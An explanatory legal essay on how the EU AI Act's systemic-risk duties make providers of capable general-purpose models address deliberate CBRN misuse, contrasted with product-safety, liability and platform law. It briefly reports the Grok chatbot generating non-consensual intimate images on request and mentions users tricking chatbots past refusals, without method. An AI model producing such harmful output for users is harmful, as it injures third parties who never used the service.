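# Deliberate CBRN Misuse and the Duties of AI Model Providers under the EU AI Act

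## Which AI models do the EU's systemic-risk rules cover, and what do they require?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, exam scoring and medical devices. A shorter part, Chapter V, concerns the makers of the large models used in chatbots, coding assistants and research tools. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk that someone uses a model to help carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. This harm would come from a person misusing a model that works as its maker built it.

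CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the label covers weapons, materials, attacks and accidents of these four kinds. Governments group them because each kind can injure very large numbers of people or make places unusable, though the weapons and materials differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain and use.

### Systems, models and providers

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model is the component that makes these inferences. A website chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool. The same model may also be part of a legal research product and a laboratory assistant, which are separate systems, often from separate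 companies.

EU legislators classified AI systems by use and AI models by capability, because a model that can do almost anything has no single use to classify it by. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels for systems: banned practices, high-risk uses, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. "High-risk" is a label for systems and "systemic risk" is a label for models, so a model can be classified as having systemic risk without being part of a high-risk system.

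Chapter V applies only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Nobody can check a model against a complete list of tasks, so the European Commission sets out a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

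A common rule of thumb makes such figures easier to picture. Training compute comes to roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments on which it trains):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By that rule, a one-billion-parameter model trained on about 17 trillion tokens uses 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission added the language condition because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which it believes gives them a wider range of capabilities than models with any other type of output. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a model that misses the criterion still counts if it is in fact general. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the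 Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers who ignore them take a risk.

A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2(1)(a), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A laboratory in California or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris once it offers its model in the EU.

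### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. Articles 51 and 52 set the rules for classifying models this way. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's online edition, reproduces both articles with their recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.

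A model usually falls under the systemic-risk rules because it has "high-impact capabilities". Recital 111 describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. Applying this test directly would require agreed benchmarks. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would be just above that threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under recital 111, the total includes both the main training run and other work meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

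Compute is a practical measure because a provider knows it early. Training at this scale needs processors allocated well in advance, so the company can tell that it will cross the threshold before it does. Article 52(1) therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. Recital 112 stresses the value of early notice for models that a company plans to release as open source, because safety measures are harder to apply after release.

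Compute is a much weaker measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so Article 51(3) has the Commission adjust the thresholds by delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) when needed to reflect the state of the art. The problem is worse for CBRN because training compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not which subjects the model has mastered. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can be poor at laboratory biology, while one trained with far less can be excellent at one hazardous speciality.

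The Act corrects for some of this in two ways. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model is still classified as having systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In doing so, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. It may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required.

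A provider whose model has been designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, without disclosing trade secrets.

An openly released model can still be classed as having systemic risk. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

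### The four duties

Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) adds four duties to the basic ones. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, the provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously);
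2. assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the model could create at Union level, along with the sources of those risks, whether they arise from its development, its release on the market or its use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report the relevant information to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
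4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The fourth item also affects misuse, because someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model without the provider's filters and account checks. Weak security can therefore undo whatever the provider did under the second item.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives almost no indication of how much is enough. It sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable and prescribes no particular test. Providers do not need a licence before releasing a model. The article does not mention weapons; CBRN risks are covered through the definition of systemic risk and recital 110.

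### What signing the Code of Practice gives a provider

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 after a drafting process that involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third and last chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to what the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page calls the "small number" of providers subject to Article 55.

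Signing the Code is voluntary and does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", though several commentators write that it does. In EU product law, this term means that if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, its product is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Article 55(2) uses weaker wording for codes of practice, which providers may rely on "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence of the article grants the presumption of conformity only for compliance with harmonised standards.

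In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code itself states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In July 2026, Parliament and Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its Recital 41 states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding in the way an article is, but this one shows how the legislators interpret the Act, and it agrees with the plain wording of Article 55(2).

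Signing the Code of Practice gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, using measures already set out in the code. The Commission has also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties. If a signatory follows every measure and the Commission still thinks its mitigation of a CBRN risk is inadequate, having signed will support its claim to have complied but will not prove it.

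The 2026 amendments made one change to this arrangement by removing the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision that would have given the code general validity across the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations of Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In making its assessment, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

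The change did not update Article 55(2), which still refers to an "approved" code. Recital 41 addresses this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate, although it cites Article 54(2), apparently instead of 55(2).

### When the rules apply

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V duties begin for models new to the market |
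| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, therefore, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes this period as time for providers to work with the AI Office before the Commission could request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. A provider that neglected its risk assessment in November 2025, for example, was still in breach, but the Commission could not yet act on it.

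Under a two-year transition, a model that was on the market before August 2025 can lawfully remain there until August 2027 without meeting Article 55. Companies replace their leading hosted models quickly, so the transition matters most for older models that people have already downloaded and still use.

The amending regulation moved none of these dates, though it did postpone other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk *systems*, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. In Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), it amended only the paragraph of Article 56 on approving codes of practice. The classification rules, the compute threshold and the four duties have not changed since 2024. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, also says that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose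 models. The AI Office did gain wider powers in July 2026, but they apply to systems that a provider builds on its own model.

### Biological models that may fall outside

The systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, a model that is not general-purpose cannot be classified as posing systemic risk, however dangerous it may be. This limits the rules' coverage of biological risk, because some of the most powerful AI tools in biology are specialized.

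*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the systemic-risk rules cover ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of what is known about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing treatments and vaccines, and potentially useful to someone who wants to cause harm. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, while the two larger ones are offered through an online service with safety filtering.

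Their case for including ESM3 draws on the Act. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. With little retraining, the model can generate sequences, predict structures, annotate functions and design proteins step by step. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should weigh when it designates a model, which would make little sense if no biological model could qualify. Recital 110 also names CBRN risks, including the lowering of barriers to weapons development.

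To show that the risk is worth regulating, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven broad stages and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. This is the weakest part of the paper, because the ratings are qualitative judgements without measurements behind them, and the scheme compresses the practical obstacles (materials, laboratory access, avoiding detection) into a single step. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. The legal argument does not depend on the ratings being right, though, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess possible risks, and uncertainty about the size of a risk is a reason to assess it.

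The Commission's guidelines count against including ESM3 in the Act's scope, because it produces proteins and does not generate language in any ordinary sense. The guidelines also give an example of an out-of-scope model that closely resembles ESM3, one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems. Recital 99 also supports excluding ESM3, since its examples of flexible generation are text, audio, images and video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

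The guidelines may exclude protein models less firmly than that conclusion suggests. The European Commission calls its criterion "indicative", and paragraph 20 allows for models that fail it but are exceptionally general. The weather example also depends partly on whether the model can do only a narrow set of tasks. The question is therefore whether half a dozen different jobs within protein science count as "a wide range of distinct tasks" or as variations of one task. The Act does not define generality, so either reading is possible, but the narrower one seems more natural because a protein model cannot draft a letter or write a program.

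Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the guideline threshold, as the training compute of the *smallest* ESM3, but their other figures do not support this. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one pass through 771 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), so the model would have needed some 165 passes to reach the stated total. The 98-billion-parameter version would need only two or three, so the figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the freely downloadable model, which worries them most, meets neither the compute criterion nor the language criterion, and the version that meets the compute criterion is already behind an access filter.

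They propose four remedies, which could be combined. First, the Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). It would then have to find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which would be hard to justify for a specialist model unless equivalence means equivalence within its own field. Second, the Commission could revise its guidelines on its own, either dropping the language condition or adding a test for generality within a domain. Third, the legislators could amend Article 51 so that systemic risk no longer depends on general-purpose status. This would be the most durable fix but also the slowest, and when they amended the Act in July 2026, they left both Article 51 and the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. The fourth remedy lies outside the AI Act, in export controls on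 dual-use goods or the proposed European Biotech Act. Export controls would apply to a model crossing the Union's border but do little to prevent misuse by someone already inside the Union.

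## How does EU product-safety law treat a user who intends harm?

EU product-safety law requires manufacturers to plan for careless users and, for connected products, for hackers. It generally doesn't require them to plan for a customer who uses a properly working product to hurt someone. The AI Act departs from that pattern in its duties on CBRN misuse.

People use the word "misuse" for three quite different situations:

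- Careless misuse: a cook uses a kitchen knife to prise open a tin, and the blade snaps. The cook ignores the knife's purpose but doesn't mean to injure anyone.
- An attack on the product: an outsider breaks into the control software of a butcher's internet-connected slicing machine and starts the blade while an employee is cleaning it. The attacker has made a safe product unsafe.
- Deliberate misuse: someone stabs a neighbour with the kitchen knife. The knife is sharp, as it should be, and has no fault.

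A person who asks a working AI model for help with a weapon is in the same position as the person with the knife. The main EU product laws deal with the other two situations in these provisions:

| Law | Careless misuse | Attack on the product |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Articles 3(2) and 6(1)(f) | Article 6(1)(g) |
| Machinery Regulation | Annex III, section 1.1.2 | Annex III, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 |
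| Cyber Resilience Act | Articles 3(24), 3(25) and 6(a) | Article 6(a) and Annex I |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Articles 3(13) and 9(2)(b) | Article 15(5) |

None of the four has an express provision on users who set out to harm others with a sound product.

### Careless misuse

The General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers consumer goods wherever no more specific EU law deals with the same risk. Under Article 5, businesses may sell only safe products, which Article 3(2) defines as those that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Manufacturers must therefore consider foreseeable uses beyond those in their instructions. Article 6(1)(f), for example, covers products whose appearance is likely to lead consumers to use them in unintended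 ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) mention a bar of soap that looks like a cupcake and a detergent decorated with cartoon characters.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and mostly applies from 20 January 2027, sets out the manufacturer's task in more detail. Annex III defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use in a way not intended in the instructions "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any such misuse. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the injuries would be, and decides whether to reduce the risk. If so, it must first design out the hazard as far as possible, then add protective measures for what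 remains, and finally inform users of any risk still left.

Careless misuse in this sense can involve a deliberate choice. A butcher who removes a guard to work faster knows he is breaking the instructions, but he doesn't want to lose a finger. Manufacturers have to expect such misuse, and section 1.4.1 of Annex III requires guards that are "not easy to by-pass or render non-operational". Deliberate misuse differs because the user intends the injury.

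The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, has similar definitions. Under Article 3(23), a product's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Article 3(25) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

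These definitions leave open which behaviour a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The Commission answers the question in its Blue Guide, a handbook on the rules that many EU product laws share. Most of those rules follow the New Legislative Framework, a set of acts from 2008 that standardised definitions, conformity checks and the duties of manufacturers and importers. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes the guide as useful but not binding, and reports that the 2022 edition was still the latest in November 2025.

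The Blue Guide limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers should consider how the average user would reasonably use the product. They do not have to expect users to disregard the lawful conditions of use. If a manufacturer intends a professional machine tool for trained workers under supervision, it is not responsible when a rental company rents the tool to untrained consumers.

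The word "lawful" excludes the stabbing example but not the tin example, but it does not appear in the definitions in the General Product Safety Regulation, the Machinery Regulation or the Cyber Resilience Act. The clearest statement that manufacturers can ignore criminal users therefore comes from guidance that does not bind courts.

### Attacks on the product

Product-safety law came to address hackers because of connected products. Under Article 6(1)(g) of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a safety assessment must consider, where the nature of the product requires it, whether cybersecurity features protect the product against "external influences, including malicious third parties". Recital 25 gives the example of an outsider hacking a product or changing its characteristics.

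The Machinery Regulation applies the same idea to equipment such as the butcher's slicing machine. A machine's control system must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. The fact that an intruder acted criminally would not excuse a manufacturer that neglected these duties.

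Under recital 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation as originally published, measures against malicious third parties should be proportionate and "limited to the protection of the safety of the product". The manufacturer has to stop an outsider from making the slicing machine hazardous, but doesn't have to stop the owner from using a sound machine for violence.

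The Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction. Article 3(42) defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has exploited in a system "without permission of the system owner". Fraud that someone commits on his own laptop falls outside this definition because he owns the system. The manufacturer must make the laptop secure, and that duty protects him as much as anyone else.

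Liability law, which decides who pays compensation after harm occurs, also distinguishes attacks from deliberate misuse. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers and some other businesses liable for harm that defective products cause to people. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

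Under Article 13 of the directive, a business cannot reduce its liability because "an act or omission of a third party" contributed to the damage alongside the defect. The Commission's original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces, used the same phrase and preserved national rules on recovering money from others who share the blame. If a hacker injures the butcher's employee by exploiting a security defect, the employee can therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover the money from the hacker.

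The stabbing victim can't rely on this rule, because the knife has no defect. The third party's act counts against the manufacturer only if the manufacturer also did something wrong.

AI models make it harder to distinguish attacks from deliberate misuse. A user who tricks a chatbot into answering a request it would otherwise refuse has defeated a security measure, much as a hacker does. But this user is the provider's own customer and wants the model's help, whereas an intruder who tampers with a butcher's machine wants it to malfunction. The potential victims are strangers who have never used the chatbot. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole episode as deliberate misuse, and the trick as a means to it.

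### Deliberate misuse of a sound product

A knife manufacturer has very few duties concerning stabbings. Article 9(7) of the General Product Safety Regulation waives safety instructions for products that people can use safely without them. The European Commission gives knives as an example, because consumers know the risks well. Under Article 6(2), the availability of less risky products "shall not constitute grounds for considering a product to be a dangerous product", so a pointed knife does not count as dangerous just because knives with rounded tips also cut vegetables and are harder to stab with. Manufacturers must report serious accidents that their products cause, but a stabbing is not an accident in the ordinary sense.

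A company that sells millions of knives can be almost certain that someone will use one in an assault. If "reasonably foreseeable" meant only "predictable", the manufacturer would have to include assaults in its risk analysis. The knife could still stay on the market, since Article 3(2) permits "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and a useful kitchen knife can always wound. Assessing assaults might therefore not change the knife, but the manufacturer would have to look for ways to reduce the risk and record what it found.

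The same question arises for AI because the Commission's guidelines state that the General Product Safety Regulation covers software, including chatbots. A chatbot offered to consumers must therefore be safe. The guidelines discuss harm to users' mental health, such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep, but neither they nor Article 6 of the Regulation mentions customers who want to injure other people.

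A regulator could still try to bring CBRN misuse within the General Product Safety Regulation's "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". But Article 2(1) limits the regulation to risks that specific EU safety requirements don't cover, and Article 55 of the AI Act already covers CBRN misuse for the most capable models. The regulation could matter more for a weaker chatbot that falls outside Article 55, although such a chatbot would usually be less useful to an attacker.

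### Why manufacturers rarely answer for criminal users

One reason is both moral and legal. The manufacturer sold the same knife to many cooks, and only the attacker later made a free decision to stab someone with it. Many legal systems treat such a free and deliberate act, known as a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act), as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm.

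As an exception to this principle, an intervening choice doesn't excuse someone who had a duty to guard against it. A night watchman who leaves the door unlocked is partly responsible if a burglar walks in. Likewise, the manufacturer of the slicing machine has a duty under the Machinery Regulation to prepare for intruders. Responsibility therefore normally lies with the person who freely chose to cause harm, but legislators can assign some of it to others by creating a duty.

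There are also practical reasons not to give knife manufacturers a duty to prevent stabbings. A manufacturer rarely meets the buyer, has no control after the sale and can't make a blade that cuts only food. A strict duty would leave everyone with worse knives. These reasons are weaker for a service that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can see what a user requests, refuse it and close the account without affecting other users.

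Criminal law deals directly with the attacker, and sometimes with those who help. For example, Directive (EU) 2017/541 on combating terrorism requires member states to criminalise developing CBRN weapons for terrorist purposes. They must also criminalise teaching someone to make weapons while knowing that the person intends to use those skills for terrorism. A company that knows only that some unidentified customer might have such a plan would not normally meet this knowledge requirement.

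The threat of punishment is a reasonable main defence against many crimes, but a poorer one against an attack that could kill thousands of people, because a trial repairs very little of the harm and some attackers expect to die. Criminal law allows the police to intervene while an attack is being prepared, but they can do so only if they find out about it.

For some dangerous goods, EU law controls who may obtain them. Recital 16 of the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons covered by Directive (EU) 2021/555, the EU's firearms law, to "avoid legislating twice on the same product". The firearms directive focuses on the buyer, who must have a good reason to own the weapon and must not be likely to endanger anyone. A safety test of the gun alone would miss the main danger, because a gun that fires accurately is a sound product.

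Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 covers explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make explosives. Members of the public may not buy restricted precursors above set concentrations without a licence from a member state. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, so they have to consider whether a customer intends harm, even though the product is correctly labelled.

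Access rules of this kind depend on an identifiable item and a point of sale. They are much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model because the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student, a factory engineer or an attacker. A legislator could require a licence to use the whole model, but that would restrict millions of harmless users. The alternative is to control particular requests, which only someone operating the model can do.

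### Online platforms and intentional manipulation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, contains the closest precedent for a general duty to plan for malicious users. Its heaviest obligations apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, which must, under Article 34, assess systemic risks from their services. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts these risks into four categories: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being.

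Under Article 34(2), companies must also analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service", including through inauthentic use or automated exploitation, affects those risks. Suppose a group runs thousands of fake accounts to spread a false story before an election. The platform's posting and sharing functions work as designed, but the group is using them to harm others, so the company must take that into account and adopt reasonable measures in response.

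Hacker and colleagues also give an example involving both a platform and an AI model. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X. Users who request such images are deliberately misusing the service, and it responds as they hoped. The companies' position differs from a knife manufacturer's because they had continuing control over both the tool and the place where its output spread.

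The precedent is limited because Article 34 of the Digital Services Act applies only to services that already have a very large number of users. A platform with a million users is outside it, however dangerous its functions. The AI Act selects models mainly by capability, which suits CBRN risk better because one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better overall, because the AI Act ties the concept to the most advanced models. Their argument is strongest for harms such as discrimination, which less advanced models can also cause on a large scale.

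They also report the common criticism that the Digital Services Act never defines systemic risk and so leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. A broad duty to consider malicious users can likewise leave a company unsure how much it must do.

### High-risk AI systems under the AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act keeps the older product-safety approach. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The definition in the Cyber Resilience Act is nearly identical.

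The provider's intended purpose largely decides whether the strict rules apply. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain existing EU laws. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A Mondaq article on the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines reports that a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under that annex. The provider must make this assessment before release.

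Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use and, under Article 9(2)(b), evaluate risks that may emerge "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must then adopt measures against these risks, but Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

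For example, a manager might treat recruitment software's ranking as a final decision and never read the applications, which is careless misuse and clearly covered. A rejected applicant might break into the system and change the scores, which is an attack under Article 15(5). It is less clear what the provider must do about an employer who uses the software to find and reject pregnant applicants.

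The answer depends on Article 3(13) of the AI Act, which defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

On a broad reading, reasonably foreseeable misuse includes an employer's use of hiring software to discriminate. Discrimination in hiring is human behaviour, and a provider of hiring software can easily foresee it. Article 3(13) doesn't contain the Blue Guide's word "lawful". The Machinery Regulation refers to "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts", so malicious behaviour is not by nature unforeseeable. The broad reading also fits the purpose of Article 9, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An applicant who loses a job to discrimination suffers the same harm whether the employer acted carelessly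 or on purpose.

The narrow reading relies on the history of the term. Lawmakers took "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from machinery law, where it describes people who take shortcuts, lose concentration or misunderstand instructions. Recital 65 of the AI Act explains the concept with the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which also appears in the Machinery Regulation's definition. EU legislators usually say so explicitly when they want manufacturers to prepare for malice, as they did for attacks in Article 15(5). Recital 110, on general-purpose models, likewise refers to "intentional misuse", where "intentional" would add little if "misuse" always included intent.

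Article 13 of the AI Act also supports the narrow reading. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe foreseeable misuse that could create risks. If this included malicious use, providers would have to tell every customer how someone might abuse the system. A general warning might satisfy the duty without explaining how to carry out the abuse, so this problem does not rule out the broad reading. Still, the requirement suggests that the drafters were thinking of customers who want to avoid causing harm.

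The Act's background better supports the narrow reading, but the wording of Article 3(13) doesn't require it. A court could instead treat malicious use as reasonably foreseeable misuse only where it is common, specific to the system and preventable through design. Discrimination by an employer might meet those conditions, but an employer's highly unusual criminal plan would not. No authority has yet had to decide the question, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

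Even the broad reading would do little about CBRN misuse. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot does not become one because a user wants help with a weapon. Its provider never intended that purpose, and Annex III doesn't list it. Article 25 can transfer a provider's duties to someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, but a person planning an attack is very unlikely to carry out duties such as risk management. The duty to address this misuse therefore has to fall on the model's provider, and it comes from Article 55, read with recital 110.

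## Where does the AI Act make deliberate CBRN misuse the provider's concern?

A provider's duty to plan for customers who want to build weapons follows from three passages of the AI Act read together: the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), the duty to assess and mitigate that risk in Article 55(1)(b), and the explanation in recital 110. No sentence in the Act states the duty outright.

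Under Chapter V of the AI Act, neither the definition nor the duty depends on what the provider intended. Suppose a company offers a model for office work and bans weapons-related use in its terms of service, but a customer asks the model for help with a chemical attack. Under product-safety law, but not under Chapter V, the company could answer that a crime is outside its product's intended purpose and isn't behaviour that a manufacturer has to expect.

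### Foreseeable harm in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. A systemic risk must meet these conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
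- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain of companies that build on a model and bring it to users.

In this definition, "reasonably foreseeable" describes negative effects, whereas in Article 3(13) it describes the human behaviour behind the misuse of an AI system. The legislators defined that product-law concept of misuse in the same article but did not use it for models. They also left out "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines only for systems. The office-work company therefore has to ask whether serious harm to the public is a foreseeable result of making its model available, regardless of whether it advertised, tolerated or banned the use that would cause the harm.

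Foreseeing harm does require foreseeing the conduct that causes it, as the company could object, but the definition places no limit on that conduct. It omits the word "lawful", which the Commission's Blue Guide uses to exclude criminal behaviour from a manufacturer's analysis. "Public security" would also cover little if deliberate acts didn't count, since threats to it come largely from people who intend them.

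An unlikely attack can still be the provider's concern, because Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose, for illustration, that a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten deaths a year, the same as for a hazard that kills exactly ten people every year. The Act doesn't require providers to multiply probability by severity, but a provider can't dismiss a risk of grave harm merely by showing that the harm is improbable.

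The definition accepts either reach or harmful effects, so the risk can be systemic even if few people use the model. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hard to argue if a library or a much older model would help an attacker just as much. An attack with consequences wholly outside Europe may not count either, because the definition refers to the Union market and Article 55(1)(b) refers to systemic risks "at Union level". A disease outbreak that began abroad would still count if it could spread to the Union.

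### Anyone's use in Article 55(1)(b)

Article 55(1)(b), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systemic risks that may stem from the development, the placing on the market "or the use" of a model. It doesn't specify a user or limit the use to what is intended or lawful. The wording is still in force, since Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and has the same sentence.

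*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Signatories therefore can't argue that "use" means only their own use, or use by the businesses they supply. The Code also lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" who might misuse a model among the possible sources of systemic risk. A voluntary code can't widen a regulation, so a provider that hasn't signed could dispute the definition. It would struggle to defend a narrower one, though, because customers account for most of the use of any commercial model, and a duty that ignored them would cover very little.

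The Act's exception for personal use does not narrow the uses that a provider must consider under Article 55. The exception is in Article 3(4), which defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. It only determines who has a deployer's duties, so a lone attacker at home may have no duties under the Act.

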